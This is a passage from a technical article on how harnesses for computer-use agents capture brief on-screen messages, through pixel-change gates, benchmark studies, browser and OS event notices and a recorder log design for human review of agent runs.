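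An option that uses fewer resources is to sample the screen at a fixed rate, such as three frames per second. Most samples are nearly identical, so a harness can add a *pixel-change gate*, which keeps a sample only if enough pixels differ from the last one kept.

The table shows what an hour of each would amount to, at the 1,000 to 1,800 tokens per screenshot given earlier.

| Method | Frames per hour | Tokens if the model received them all |
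|---|---|---|
| One frame every 5 seconds | 720 | 0.7 to 1.3 million |
| 3 per second | 10,800 | 11 to 19 million |
| Video, 30 per second | 108,000 | 108 to 194 million |
| 3 per second with a 1% gate | about 160 in one experiment | 0.2 to 0.3 million |

The last row comes from Li and Shi's runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their harness kept 211 extra frames over 100 tasks, which took 77 minutes altogether. If it sampled throughout, it kept about 1.5% of the frames it sampled. A page playing a video would make it keep far more.

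Frame counts are a poor measure of how much work a dataset covers. Nayak and colleagues point out that the 2 million screenshots in an earlier dataset would make less than 20 hours of video. But if those screenshots had been taken five seconds apart, they would span about 2,800 hours of work.

Video is well suited to human reviewers. In OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026), an example for developers, the program saves the whole session as an .mp4 file, while the model receives only screenshots. The code stops and downloads the recording in a block that runs even if the agent crashes, which is worth copying because the example ends by deleting the virtual machine that made the recording. The file name includes the start time to the second, but the code doesn't save a list of action times with the video, so a reviewer would need a log like the one in the second section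 to match the video to the agent's steps.

### What a pixel-change gate lets through

Published gates differ by a factor of 25 in the share of pixels that must change. Li and Shi skip a sample if fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed. Xu uses the same kind of test to cancel clicks when the screen has changed, rather than to select frames for the model. Xu's threshold is 0.2%, and a pixel counts as changed if its brightness differs by more than 20 levels out of 255. Su and colleagues use 0.04%, after shrinking the frame and ignoring very small regions such as a blinking cursor.

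Xu also measured how much of the screen some typical events change. On an idle Ubuntu desktop, less than 0.05% of the pixels changed per second. A dialog in the middle of the screen changed 8.9%, and a notification banner of 380 by 90 pixels changed 1.1%, which would only just pass a 1% gate.

Many toasts are smaller. A dark toast measuring 300 by 48 pixels covers 1.6% of a 1280 by 720 screen, so a 1% gate keeps the frame. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, the same toast covers only 0.7%, so the gate discards the frame. Shrinking the frames first makes no difference, because the toast shrinks with them. A 0.2% gate would keep the frame on both screens.

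Text that appears on an unchanged background is harder to detect, because only the pixels of the letters change. A short validation message might change 500 pixels, or 0.02% of a 1920 by 1080 screen, which is below all three gates. The same goes for a number that changes in a form field. A pixel-change gate is therefore reasonable for catching toasts and dialogs but poor for catching form values.

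A limit on the number of frames per step can also discard messages. A toast normally uses two frames, one when it appears and one when it closes. But if a video is playing on the page, every sample may pass the gate, and three samples per second will reach a limit of five frames in 1.7 seconds. The harness then loses everything later in the step if it keeps the first five frames, or everything earlier if it keeps the latest five.

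This function samples the screen three times per second and applies Xu's threshold:

```python
import time
import numpy as np

def record(grab, save, running, gate=0.002, rate=3):
    kept = None
    while running():
        start = time.monotonic()
        image = grab()                                # a Pillow image
        gray = np.asarray(image.convert("L"), dtype=int)
        if kept is None or (abs(gray - kept) > 20).mean() >= gate:
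            save(image, start)
            kept = gray
        time.sleep(max(0, 1 / rate - (time.monotonic() - start)))
```

The function has to run in its own thread, since otherwise it would stop whenever the harness waits for the model. To choose a threshold, you can trigger the smallest message that matters in the application and check whether the function saves a frame showing it. You can then leave the screen idle for a minute and count the frames it saves anyway. For the session record, a threshold that is too low is better than one that is too high, because the extra files take up very little disk space.

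### How Li and Shi use the extra frames

Li and Shi's June 2026 paper is the most detailed test of sending such frames to the model. Their software sits between the browser and any model that accepts images, and it needs no retraining. In each step:

1. The software samples the screen about three times per second between the agent's steps, and keeps the samples that pass the 1% gate.
2. It also records sound. If the volume rises above a threshold, a speech recognition program transcribes what was said.
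3. The harness sends the model up to five of the extra frames, along with the usual screenshot and the transcript. It adds a list of the controls on the page and a text history of earlier steps.
4. The model returns an action and a short description of anything visually new.
5. The harness later drops the images but keeps the descriptions and transcripts as text.

In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to count the customer reviews that contained the word "excellent" in a carousel that showed one review at a time. In its first step, it noted that the second review didn't contain the word. In its next two steps, it described the fifth and first reviews, and an extra frame caught part of another during a transition. It then gave the correct answer, 2. The descriptions quoted from the log mention only four of the five reviews, so the agent may have relied partly on the list of controls or a lucky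 guess.

Li and Shi built a benchmark for this, DynaCU-Bench, with 100 browser tasks, ten in each of ten families: podcasts, meetings, screen recordings, carousels, dashboards, toasts and similar messages, phone calls, interviews, shared documents and games. In one toast task, the agent has to click "Accept" on a cookie banner before it closes. A run ends after 15 steps or when time runs out. Most configurations had only one run per task.

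### Where Claude's gain from 38 to 82 comes from

With ordinary screenshots, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 38 of the 100 tasks. With Li and Shi's full method it completed 82. They also measured what happened as they added the parts one at a time:

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screenshots | 38 | |
| List of controls added to the prompt | 57 | +19 |
| Extra frames added | 58 | +1 |
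| Speech transcripts added | 64 | +6 |
| Model's own descriptions added | 82 | +18 |

The largest single gain came from a prompt change that added no frames. The new prompt also helped on static pages. On 50 tasks using such pages, the full method raised Claude's score from 43 to 50, although the gate kept only seven extra frames in total.

The results by family suggest that the 18-point gain from descriptions isn't a delayed benefit of the extra frames, even though the descriptions are meant to say what those frames show. The whole gain came from three families: podcasts rose from 1 to 9 tasks out of ten, meetings from 4 to 10 and phone calls from 4 to 9. On the four purely visual families (screen recordings, carousels, dashboards and toasts), the total fell from 37 to 35. Describing frames can't explain the gains on podcasts and phone calls, because the podcast runs contained only three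 extra frames in total and the phone runs none. Perhaps having to write something down makes the model use the transcript better. The three families still scored 9, 10 and 9 when the harness discarded the descriptions right after the model wrote them.

Li and Shi also removed only the frames from the full method, and Claude's score fell from 82 to 72. Frames therefore added 10 points when the model also wrote descriptions, compared with 1 point when it didn't. Li and Shi report that this gain was concentrated in toasts and carousels. Ten points is probably a slight overestimate, because three runs of the full method scored 82, 78 and 76, which average about 7 points more than the single run without frames.

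Toasts are the family that matters most here:

| Model | Toast tasks completed with ordinary screenshots | With the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Fara-7B | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Together the five models went from 10 to 34 out of 50, which is too large an increase to be chance. The full method clearly helps with toasts, but the table doesn't show that the extra frames are the reason. Claude took 38 steps on its ten toast tasks, and the gate kept seven extra frames across six of those steps. So at least four of the ten tasks had no extra frame, and Claude must have completed at least three of those.

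The list of controls is another possible explanation. While a cookie banner is open, the list probably includes its "Accept" button, so the model can choose the button by number instead of estimating its coordinates. Every version with extra frames but no descriptions scored 8 or 9 on the toast tasks, including one that took a frame each second. But all of those versions also had the list, and the breakdown by family doesn't include a version with the list and no frames.

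Scores on ten tasks also vary a lot. Claude completed 9 of the toast tasks without descriptions, 4 when it wrote descriptions and the harness discarded them, and 9 when the harness kept them. Li and Shi reasonably attribute the drop to chance, but it is as large as Claude's gain over ordinary screenshots. Even if that gain came from only five tasks changing, all in the method's favor, five changes that were equally likely to go either way would all go the same way one time in 16.

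### Results on newer models

The value of the frames depends on the model. Adding them to transcripts and descriptions raised the score by 6 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but lowered it by 2 on GPT-5.4 and by 12 on Gemini 3 Flash. On GPT-5.4, the choice of service apparently mattered much more than the frames did. The full method scored 57 in Li and Shi's main test of that model and 70 in this one, which accessed the model through a different service.

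Gemini 3 Flash completed 57 tasks with everything except the extra frames, and 45 with the frames added. Li and Shi attribute this to dilution, meaning that extra images, whatever they show, make the model worse at choosing where to act. To test this, they ran 50 visual tasks with different images in place of the frames. The model completed 24 tasks with no extra images, 18 with the real frames, 17 with random noise and 20 with copies of the ordinary screenshot. These results fit that explanation, but none of the differences is statistically significant.

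The breakdown of the 12-point loss makes the explanation less convincing. Nine of the 12 lost tasks came from the four families that depend on sound, which should produce few extra frames (in Claude's runs, they produced 21 over 134 steps). On toasts and dashboards, Gemini 3 Flash completed 11 of 20 tasks with ordinary screenshots, 2 with only the new prompt format, and 1 with the full method, so most of the loss there came from the format, before any frames were added.

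Su and colleagues published the most useful follow-up in November 2026. They reran the method on two newer models, MiMo-V2.6-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, running each of the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that don't need sound three times. They removed the list of controls, so the ordinary agent and Li and Shi's version both worked from images and the history of the run.

| | Ordinary screenshots | Li and Shi's method without the list |
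|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash, all 49 tasks | 39.5% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, all 49 tasks | 34.7% | 34.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash, ten toast tasks | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The gain disappeared, and on the toast tasks each version succeeded in 11 of 30 attempts. This was partly because the gate kept only one extra frame for every three steps on those tasks. Su and colleagues were comparing the method with a competing one of their own, and they had removed the part that helped Claude most. Even so, this is the cleanest test of the frames themselves, and it suggests that the list of controls accounted for much of the gain in the original results.

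The effect on cost also reversed. In the original experiment, the full method halved Claude's token cost because the agent needed 4.8 steps per task instead of 10.7. In Su and colleagues' OSWorld runs, the method raised the cost by 52% with MiMo-V2.6-Flash and 37% with Qwen3.8-27B because each call contained more images. Aggarwal and colleagues consider speed and cost a key barrier to wider use of these agents, so a method that adds images to every call needs to reduce the number of calls substantially.

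Extra processing can also lengthen the time between ordinary frames. With the full method, Claude's steps took 9.6 seconds on average instead of 3.8, partly because of speech transcription. Its score on the games fell from 5 to 2.

No comparable test appears to have been published for the strongest current models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. They may not behave like Claude Sonnet 4.6, because even two generations of Gemini Flash responded very differently. A builder can test this by running a few tasks that contain toasts, with and without the extra frames, and keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

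### Choosing frames from the whole recording

Liu and colleagues took a different approach in April 2026. Their agent, DynamicUI, works from a video of everything since its first action. Before each new action it does the following:

1. A visual encoder converts every frame into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. The software sorts the frames into three clusters of similar images and takes the central frame of each.
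3. One model writes a caption for each central frame. Another scores how relevant the frame is to the task, from 0 to 3, and how confident it is in that score, from 0 to 100.
4. If no frame reaches a relevance of 3, or no confidence score reaches 80, the software doubles the number of clusters and tries again, up to a maximum.
5. The agent receives the frames that qualify, about three on average.

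Two other modules have little to do with capturing frames. *Refinement* corrects the agent's notes when an action doesn't have the intended effect. *Reflection*, run by GPT-5.4-mini, reads the chosen frames and the history and gives the agent advice.

The test was DynamicGUIBench, the set of 149 desktop tasks that includes the "Cache Error" prompt described earlier. The best ordinary agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 15.1%, and DynamicUI, built on the same model, scored 22.1%. Frame selection alone raised the score to 17.4%, adding reflection raised it to 20.8%, and adding refinement raised it to 22.1%. Frame selection therefore added 2.3 of the 7 points, or between three and four tasks.

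The advice from GPT-5.4-mini mattered at least as much. When Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B for the reflection module instead, the whole system scored 11.3%, worse than Qwen3-VL-8B alone.

The benchmark has four categories. The number of tasks in each, below, is inferred from the published percentages.

| Category | Tasks | Ordinary agent | DynamicUI, in the table of results | DynamicUI, in the text |
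|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions, such as warnings and login failures | 16 | 25.0% | 43.8% | 31.3% |
| References to something shown briefly or done earlier | 85 | 12.3% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| Lists that change during the task | 22 | 13.6% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Actions triggered by content, such as a line in a video | 26 | 19.2% | 15.4% | 19.2% |

Liu and colleagues give one set of category scores for DynamicUI in a table and another in the text, and the two agree only for changing lists. The scores in the table add up to 33 of the 149 tasks (22.1%). Those in the text add up to 31 (20.8%), which matches the score without the refinement module, so the text probably describes an earlier version of the system. On either set, the gain on interruptions, the category closest to toasts and dialogs, is only one to three tasks out of 16.

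### Does it matter how the frames are chosen?

Li and Shi conclude that how the frames are chosen doesn't matter. They compared one frame per second, three frames per second, random frames, a pixel-change gate, and a gate that also uses an image model to judge whether the content has changed. All five scored between 56 and 58. Liu and colleagues conclude that choosing informative frames matters more than adding frames. With frames spaced evenly over the recording, their agent scored 16.8% with one frame and 16.4% with three, compared with 22.1% with their own method.

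| | Li and Shi | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6; Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Frames to choose from | those since the previous step | those since the start of the run |
| Frames sent | up to five per step | about three |
| Tasks | 100 for Claude; 50 for Qwen | 149 |
| Simple selection | 56% to 58%; 52% to 54% | 16.4% to 16.8% |
| Selection by content | 58% for Claude; not tested on Qwen | 17.4% or 22.1% |

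Most of the conflict comes from the last figure in the table. The 22.1% that Liu and colleagues give for their frame selection is also the score of their complete system, with reflection and refinement. It isn't clear from the published comparison whether the runs with evenly spaced frames also included those modules. If they didn't, the fair comparison is with 17.4%, which leaves a difference of one task, 26 against 25, and the two papers agree. If they did, choosing the frames well gained eight tasks.

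Choosing frames by content should matter more when a few frames have to cover a whole run than when they cover only the time since the last step. Suppose a run has lasted 100 seconds and the harness sends three evenly spaced frames. They are about 33 seconds apart, so a four-second message has only a 12% chance of appearing in one of them. Choosing by content can find the message, as long as the recording contains it. If the harness instead samples only the five seconds since the last step, once per second, several samples will show the message, and the harness will send at least one of them unless it discards most of the samples.

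A pixel-change gate often keeps too few frames to need choosing between them. On the toast tasks, it kept only seven extra frames across Claude's 38 steps, so the limit of five could hardly have mattered.

Li and Shi's comparison is too small to show that frame selection never matters. They ran each method once on 100 tasks, and they warn against ranking methods that are within a few points of each other. But their results suggest that a builder who samples frames from the gap since the last step can start with the simplest method. A more elaborate method is worth trying when the agent needs something from much earlier in the run.

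Frame selection like Liu and colleagues' also takes time, since it needs several model calls before each action. According to Chen and Wang, DynamicGUIBench doesn't penalize late actions, so the score doesn't reflect that delay. The delay hardly matters for a reviewer who searches a recording after the run.

### Seeing a message in time to act on it

The model usually receives an extra frame along with the next ordinary one, then takes several seconds to respond. A message captured in the extra frame may have closed by then.

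Qwen3.8-27B always clicked too late in Chen and Wang's notification task, even though it could identify the right button. Their test environment, ChronotopeGym, has a *replay* version of the task besides the versions in which the interface paused or kept running. In replay, the agent receives the same changing frames as in normal use, but its click still counts after the notification has closed. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in all 100 replay trials, so it failed in normal use only because it was slow. More frames could not have helped, because the agent had already seen what it needed.

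A faster controller did help. Chen and Wang compared Agent S3, an existing agent framework, with their own controller, Chronotope, while varying how long the notification stayed open. With the same 27B model, Agent S3 succeeded in 88% of trials at 16 seconds and in none at 8 seconds, while Chronotope succeeded in every trial at both durations. At 2 seconds, Chronotope still succeeded in 96% of trials with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. At 1 second, neither controller worked.

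Chronotope cut the median response time by 85.5%, mostly by having the model write less. Agent S3 spent about three quarters of its time writing out checks, analysis and plans. That text was unnecessary for clicking one button, but an agent that handles payments may need it.

Su and colleagues tried to shorten the delay by interrupting the main model. Their system, NightWatch, samples the screen ten times per second. When enough pixels change, a small model answers fixed questions about the new frame, such as whether it shows a dialog or an error. If it does, the harness cancels the main model's unfinished response and sends it the current frame. An ordinary toast such as "Saved" doesn't trigger an interruption.

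In one DynaCU-Bench task, a page shows a series of error toasts and the agent has to report the third code. The agent received a frame 6.5 seconds into the task, when only two codes had appeared. A new toast appeared at 7.9 seconds, NightWatch interrupted the model, and the frame taken at 8.4 seconds showed the third code, ERR-7712. The agent with NightWatch solved this task in all three runs, while the ordinary agent solved it in two of three.

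Across all ten toast tasks, however, NightWatch succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts with MiMo-V2.6-Flash, and the ordinary agent in 11. Both agents failed six of the ten tasks in every run. On the tasks that always failed, in this family and others, the model averaged 9.1 seconds of computation per step. Over all 49 tasks, NightWatch succeeded 44.2% of the time and the ordinary agent 39.5%. But when Su and colleagues rebuilt the ordinary agent's fixed wait inside their own controller, it scored 33.3%. The gain of about five points is weak evidence of an improvement, because two versions of the same baseline differed by about six.

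Interrupting the model can also make things worse, because restarting adds delay. In another of Chen and Wang's tasks, the agent had to click a balloon that drifted at 2 pixels per second. Its original click hit the balloon in all 100 trials, but when the controller restarted the model with a newer frame, the delay made every click miss. Restarting worked well when the screen changed once and then stayed the same. When a security code was replaced during the model's response, the agent entered the new code in 98 of 100 trials. Restarting is therefore more likely to help with a four-second toast if the agent only has to read it and the information stays valid than if the agent has to click it.

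The agent only had to read the delivery-address error. At three samples per second, about 12 samples would have shown the toast, and a suitable gate would have kept the first of them. The model would have received that frame together with frame 3, at 10.0 seconds, when the next customer's page was already open. The toast had closed by then, but the agent could still have gone back and added the postcode. If the message had been "Address deleted. Undo", the agent would have learned of the mistake too late to click "Undo" in the toast.

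## Recording when the interface reports an event

Sampling the screen more often still gives the harness only images, and a short error message may change too few pixels to pass a gate. The browser or the operating system often has the same message as text. *Event-triggered capture* means recording in response to events instead of at fixed times. It relies on notices that software already sends to debuggers, test tools and screen readers. In the delivery-address run, such a notice could have given the harness the words "Address not saved: postcode missing" at about 5.2 seconds.

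Each kind of notice covers only part of what happens:

| Trigger | What it supplies | Is a frame useful too? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A browser dialog opens or closes | type, text and answer | yes, from just before it opened | dialogs that the page draws; who answered |
| The browser changes page | addresses, often with a reason | yes, if a page asks for something | server redirects, unless the harness also logs network requests |
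| The page's element tree changes | new, removed and changed text | yes, to check that the text was visible | values in form fields; drawings on a canvas |
| A screen-reader message appears | the message | yes, for the same reason | messages the developer didn't mark |
| The operating system reports a window or notification | title or text, and the application | yes, because text may be missing | applications that send no events |
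| The agent acts | the action and its target | yes, from just before | whatever the software does by itself |

### Dialogs and page changes in Chrome

Playwright and many agent harnesses control Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which can also notify them of events. In the protocol definition published by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the event `javascriptDialogOpening` includes the dialog's type and text, the page's address and any default answer. `javascriptDialogClosed` includes the answer and any text typed into a prompt. When the agent deleted its duplicate records, these events would have recorded the text "Delete 14 records?" and that something clicked OK a quarter of a second later. They don't identify what clicked it, so the harness has to add that.

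The most useful frame is the last one before the dialog opened, because it shows which records the agent had ticked. A screenshot requested while the dialog is open may hang until the dialog closes.

A recorder that turns on the protocol's page events but never answers dialogs can freeze a page that worked without it. With those events on, an `alert` stalls the page if the browser has no dialog handler of its own. In that case the event's `hasBrowserHandler` field is false, and the harness has to answer the dialog itself.

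Chrome reports a file chooser only on request. The harness can take over the chooser, which stops the normal window from opening, or use an experimental setting that reports the chooser without blocking it. The event shows whether the page accepts one file or several, but not which file the agent chose. The `windowOpen` event gives the address of a new window and whether a user's action opened it.

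For page changes, `frameRequestedNavigation` gives the destination and a reason, such as a clicked link, a submitted form or a script. `frameNavigated` follows when the new page has replaced the old one. Here is what they would report for the earlier sign-in through Idento, if "Allow" submits a form:

```
3.0 s   requested   shop.example/start          anchorClick
3.2 s   completed   idento.example/authorize
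4.0 s   requested   idento.example/allow        formSubmissionPost
4.4 s   completed   partner.example/join
4.5 s   requested   shop.example/home           scriptInitiated
4.7 s   completed   shop.example/home
```

The log now contains the permission page and the visit to partner.example, which neither frame showed. It still lacks shop.example/callback, because the server redirected the browser from there before any page loaded. The protocol's separate network events record this redirect, because Chrome sends `Network.requestWillBeSent` again for each one and includes the response that caused it.

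Chrome may cancel a navigation after reporting that the page requested it, so only entries for completed navigations count as visits. Many web applications also change the address without loading a new page, which Chrome reports as `navigatedWithinDocument`. A frame of the permission page is also useful, because the page's address may list the access in codes that mean little to a reviewer.

### Changes to the element tree

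A browser holds a page as a tree of elements, and `MutationObserver` calls a function when that tree changes. MDN's *MutationObserver* lists it as available across browsers since July 2015. The harness can subscribe to added and removed elements, changed attributes and changed text, and can request the old values.

Microsoft's *Mutation observers* explains that the browser calls the function only after the current scripts have finished, and that the call can come before the browser redraws the page. An immediate screenshot may therefore not show the message, so the recorder also needs a frame from a few tenths of a second later.

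Observers don't report changes to a form field's current value, because typing in the field or filling it with a script changes a property of the field, not the tree. In the parcel example, an observer could have missed both the change from "Anna Berg" to "Anna Berger" and the cleared signature box. The harness can catch these changes by reading every field before and after each action.

An observer on the main page also misses changes inside embedded pages and inside components that keep their elements in a separate "shadow" tree. Each needs its own observer. Chrome's `addScriptToEvaluateOnNewDocument` helps with embedded pages because it installs a script in each one before that page's own scripts run.

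Recording every change would fill the log with menus and layout adjustments. The marks that developers add for screen readers are a good way to select which changes to record.

### Screen-reader messages

A *live region* is a part of a page whose changes a screen reader should announce. MDN's *ARIA live regions* lists roles that create one, including `alert` for errors and warnings, `status` for status updates and `log` for chats and similar lists. Developers can also mark any element with `aria-live`. scottohara.me's *Are we live* (2022) notes that HTML's `output` element also counts as a status region.

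Live regions don't send the page an event of their own, so the harness has to watch them with an observer:

```js
const LIVE = "[role=alert], [role=status], [role=log], output, " +
             "[aria-live=polite], [aria-live=assertive]";

new MutationObserver(records => {
  for (const r of records) {
    const parent = r.target.nodeType === 3 ? r.target.parentElement : r.target;
    const outer = parent?.closest?.(LIVE);
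    for (const node of r.type === "childList" ? r.addedNodes : [r.target]) {
      const inner = node.matches?.(LIVE) ? node : node.querySelector?.(LIVE);
      const text = (outer ? node : inner)?.textContent.trim();
      if (text) report(text, (outer ?? inner).textContent.trim());
    }
  }
}).observe(document, { childList: true, characterData: true, subtree: true });
```

`report` stands for a function that passes the data to the harness. It receives both the new text and the text of the whole region, because the new text may be unclear on its own. In MDN's example of a clock that changes from 17:33 to 17:34, a screen reader by default announces only "34".

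Screen readers generally don't announce text that was already in a live region when the region appeared, although most do for `alert`. The code reports this text anyway, which suits a recorder.

This approach misses toasts that the developer didn't mark. A second observer can record any short text that the page adds and then removes within, say, 15 seconds. It will also pick up menus and tooltips, so it makes sense to try it on the application first.

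A live region can also hold invisible text. Developers often put announcements in hidden elements, according to MDN's *Element* page on `ariaNotify()`. The recorder should therefore store the element's position, size and visibility. For example, a region one pixel wide almost certainly contains text meant only for screen readers.

`ariaNotify()` is a newer function that passes text to a screen reader without changing the element tree, so an observer misses it. Microsoft's *Creating a more accessible web with Aria Notify* (2025) gives the example of a person joining a video call. Sarah Higley, quoted in *Intent to Ship*, reported that in browsers that supported the function, Microsoft's Fluent framework already used it instead of its older announcements. web-platform-dx's *ariaNotify()* lists support in Firefox 150, from April 2026, but not in Chrome, Edge or Safari. Most builders of Chrome-based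 agents can ignore it for now, but it is worth checking support again after a browser update.

### Windows, Linux and Android

On Windows, screen readers receive events through UI Automation. Microsoft's *UI Automation Events Overview* lists events for changed properties, such as a ticked checkbox, and for windows that close. Microsoft's *AutomationEvents Enum* also lists events for windows that open and tooltips that open or close, and Microsoft's *Event Identifiers (UIAutomationClient.h)* lists one for system alerts. Applications may send events only while another program is listening, so the recorder has to subscribe before the run starts.

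UI Automation also has a "notification" event, but it is raised only if the application calls a particular function, and Microsoft makes the display text optional. An application can therefore show a message without raising an event, or raise an event with no text. The banners in the corner of a Windows desktop are separate from this event. They may trigger a window event instead, which is easy to test by sending a banner. A test in Firefox's source code on Searchfox checks that text passed to `ariaNotify()` arrives as a notification event, so a desktop recorder can capture text that a page observer misses.

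On a Linux desktop, most applications send notification banners over D-Bus, a message system for programs. This command prints them, including their text:

```
dbus-monitor "interface='org.freedesktop.Notifications'"
```

Android uses one event type, `TYPE_NOTIFICATION_STATE_CHANGED`, for both toasts and ordinary notifications. Android Developers' *AccessibilityEvent* explains that the event never links to the on-screen element, so the recorder gets only the event's own text. Source code in e Foundation's version of Android shows that the event also includes the class name, package name, time and, for an ordinary notification, the notification itself. The class name distinguishes a toast from a notification.

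In e Foundation's published version of the same project's code, a toast sends its event only if accessibility is turned on. A harness that captures screenshots without running an accessibility service may therefore get no toast events. Snackbars belong to the application's own window, so they should be reported as window-content changes. Android also has a content-change type for a field's error message, which helps in recording validation errors.

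The service described in Android Developers' *NotificationListenerService* reports when the system posts or removes an ordinary notification. It needs a separate permission and doesn't cover toasts.

### The agent's own input

The harness executes the agent's actions, so it can log them without querying the browser or the operating system. In OpenAI's design, the actions pass through an *action handler*, a function that translates the model's requests into commands. Logging in the handler records every action in a batch.

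Besides the times, the entry should include the result and both the original request and the translated command, because the handler may rename keys or convert coordinates. According to a comment in OpenAI's sample code, a command that fails may still have pressed a key, so a "failed" result doesn't prove that nothing happened.

Before a click, the harness can also log the label of the control it will hit, using the same lookup that a confirmation check uses. In a browser, `document.elementFromPoint(x, y)` returns the element at those coordinates.

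### Two earlier recorders of human work

Researchers who record people to train agents have dealt with part of this problem. PC Tracker, the recorder in *PC Agent* (2024), took screenshots continuously but kept only the latest in memory. When it detected an action, it saved that screenshot, which was about 0.1 seconds old. A screenshot taken after detection might have shown the result of the action instead of what the person acted on.

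PC Tracker recorded about 2,000 events in an hour of continuous computer use, or one every 1.8 seconds on average. These records take much less storage than video, so PC Tracker could keep screenshots at full resolution. But only the person's actions triggered a recording, so it missed any toast notification that appeared and disappeared while the person was reading.

PC Tracker also combined keystrokes. In one example, it turned nine raw actions, including corrections, into one action that typed "Hello". This is sensible for training data, but a reviewer may need the deleted characters, since some pages send text to a server while the user types.

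*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described a tool that recorded screen video, mouse and keyboard input, and accessibility trees together, then chose still frames afterwards. For a click, it went back to the moment before the mouse started moving and then to the last visibly different frame. Otherwise, the pointer might already be on the right button, which would give a model in training the answer.

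That choice would work less well for reviewing an agent, because the screen may change between the decision and the click. A reviewer needs both the frame the model received, to judge the decision, and the frame just before the click, to see what the click hit.

### The capture algorithm

The recorder below extends PC Tracker's idea to events from the interface. It keeps a *pre-event buffer*, a short rolling store of recent frames, so it can save those from just before a trigger.

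```
every 1/3 second:
    add a screenshot, stamped with now(), to the buffer
    drop screenshots older than 3 s

when any trigger fires:
    event.t = now()
    copy the event's text and other fields     # before they disappear
    mask private text
    append the event to the log                # limit frames, not text
    if there is no group, or event.t > group.start + 0.5:
        start a new group at event.t
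        schedule save(group) for group.start + 0.8
    add the event to the group

save(group):
    if every source in the group had 10 saves in the last minute:
        append "frames skipped" to the log
    else:
        save the last screenshot before group.start
        save every screenshot since then
        append their names to the log, with the group's events
```

The buffer holds nine screenshots. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, that is about 56 megabytes of uncompressed images, so memory is rarely a problem.

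One click can cause a page change, a new heading and a toast within half a second, so the recorder merges these events to avoid saving nearly the same frames three times. The half-second limit runs from the first event in the group. If it restarted with every event, a spinner could keep the group open indefinitely.

The cap applies to each source separately, so a clock that updates often can't use up the frames meant for a toast notification. Text doesn't need a cap in most applications, since ten entries per second at 300 bytes each come to about 11 megabytes per hour.

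All times should come from one clock, such as the `time.monotonic` clock in the earlier logging function. Chrome's timestamps don't work for this because its screencast frames use ordinary date and time, its page-loading events use a monotonic clock, and its dialog and `frameNavigated` events have no timestamp. The harness should stamp each event as it arrives and store any original timestamp in a separate field. If the browser runs on another machine, it is best to run the recorder there too, because network delays would otherwise shift events relative to frames.

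In the delivery-address run, the toast triggers the recorder at 5.21 seconds. At 6.01 seconds, the recorder saves the screenshots taken at 5.00, 5.33, 5.67 and 6.00 seconds. The model can benefit without seeing these extra images, because the harness can send it the one line of text with the next frame.

### Two complete entries

This is the finished entry for the toast. The recorder adds the closing time when the page removes the element.

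```json
{
  "t": 5.21,
  "closed": 9.21,
  "step": 2,
  "event": "message",
  "trigger": "MutationObserver",
  "page": "https://crm.example/customers/118",
  "role": "alert",
  "text": "Address not saved: postcode missing",
  "box": [810, 640, 300, 48],
  "visible": true,
  "last_action": {"type": "click", "target": "Save", "start": 2.8},
  "frames": {"before": "5.00.png",
             "after": ["5.33.png", "5.67.png", "6.00.png"]},
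  "sent_to_model": false,
  "masked": false
}
```

`last_action` is the most recent action, which may not have caused the message. `sent_to_model` covers both the text and the frames, and it keeps a reviewer from assuming that the agent ignored the error.

The entry for the automatically accepted dialog has different fields:

```json
{
  "t": 3.01,
  "closed": 3.26,
  "step": 1,
  "event": "dialog",
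  "trigger": "Page.javascriptDialogOpening",
  "page": "https://crm.example/records",
  "type": "confirm",
  "text": "Delete 14 records?",
  "result": "accepted",
  "user_input": "",
  "answered_by": "harness: automatic handler",
  "last_action": {"type": "click", "target": "Delete", "start": 2.8},
  "frames": {"before": "3.00.png",
             "after": ["3.33.png", "3.67.png"]},
  "sent_to_model": false,
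  "masked": false
}
```

None of the three frames shows the dialog, but the entry contains the question and the software's answer. If the model had answered through a tool call, the `answered_by` field would name that call instead.

### Playwright traces and session replay

Existing tools record much of this. Playwright can save a *trace*, a file that a reviewer opens in a viewer. It contains each Playwright command with its timing, copies of the page's elements from around the time of each command, network requests and console messages. It also includes a strip of small screenshots if the developer turns them on. The network requests include redirects, so a trace would probably have recorded the full sign-in chain.

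The trace copies the page around commands, so a toast that shows up while the model is computing may appear only in the screenshot strip. The trace also lacks the model's input, the operating system's windows and any action that didn't go through Playwright, such as a click the harness makes with a desktop tool like `xdotool`.

Session replay tools were made to show how people use a website. The widely used open-source tool rrweb saves the page's elements once, then records each change to them, along with mouse movement, scrolling and form input. A reviewer can play the session back like a video. Unlike a plain observer, rrweb records values that scripts put into form fields, so it could have shown "Anna Berg" changing to "Anna Berger".

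Because the replay is a reconstruction and not a film of the screen, fonts or images that have changed since the run may look different in it. It also lacks other applications, browser dialogs, and any menus that the operating system draws. rrweb leaves out canvas drawings by default, and recording embedded pages from other websites requires extra setup.

Either tool is a good starting point for a browser agent, but the harness's own log is still needed for the model's input and for anything that answered a dialog automatically. The tools' clocks may differ from the harness's, so it helps to record one recognizable event, such as a test message, in all the logs at the start.

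### When triggers fail

Most failures leave a recognizable sign in the record:

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A clock or spinner fires constantly | one source fills the log, with many skipped frames | exclude timers and progress bars |
| An event fires although nothing changed | identical text and frames before and after | compare the values before saving frames |
| A canvas or remote desktop sends no events | the frames change, but the log is silent | add a pixel-change trigger |
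| A message disappears before the handler reads it | an entry with a time but no text | copy the text from the event itself |
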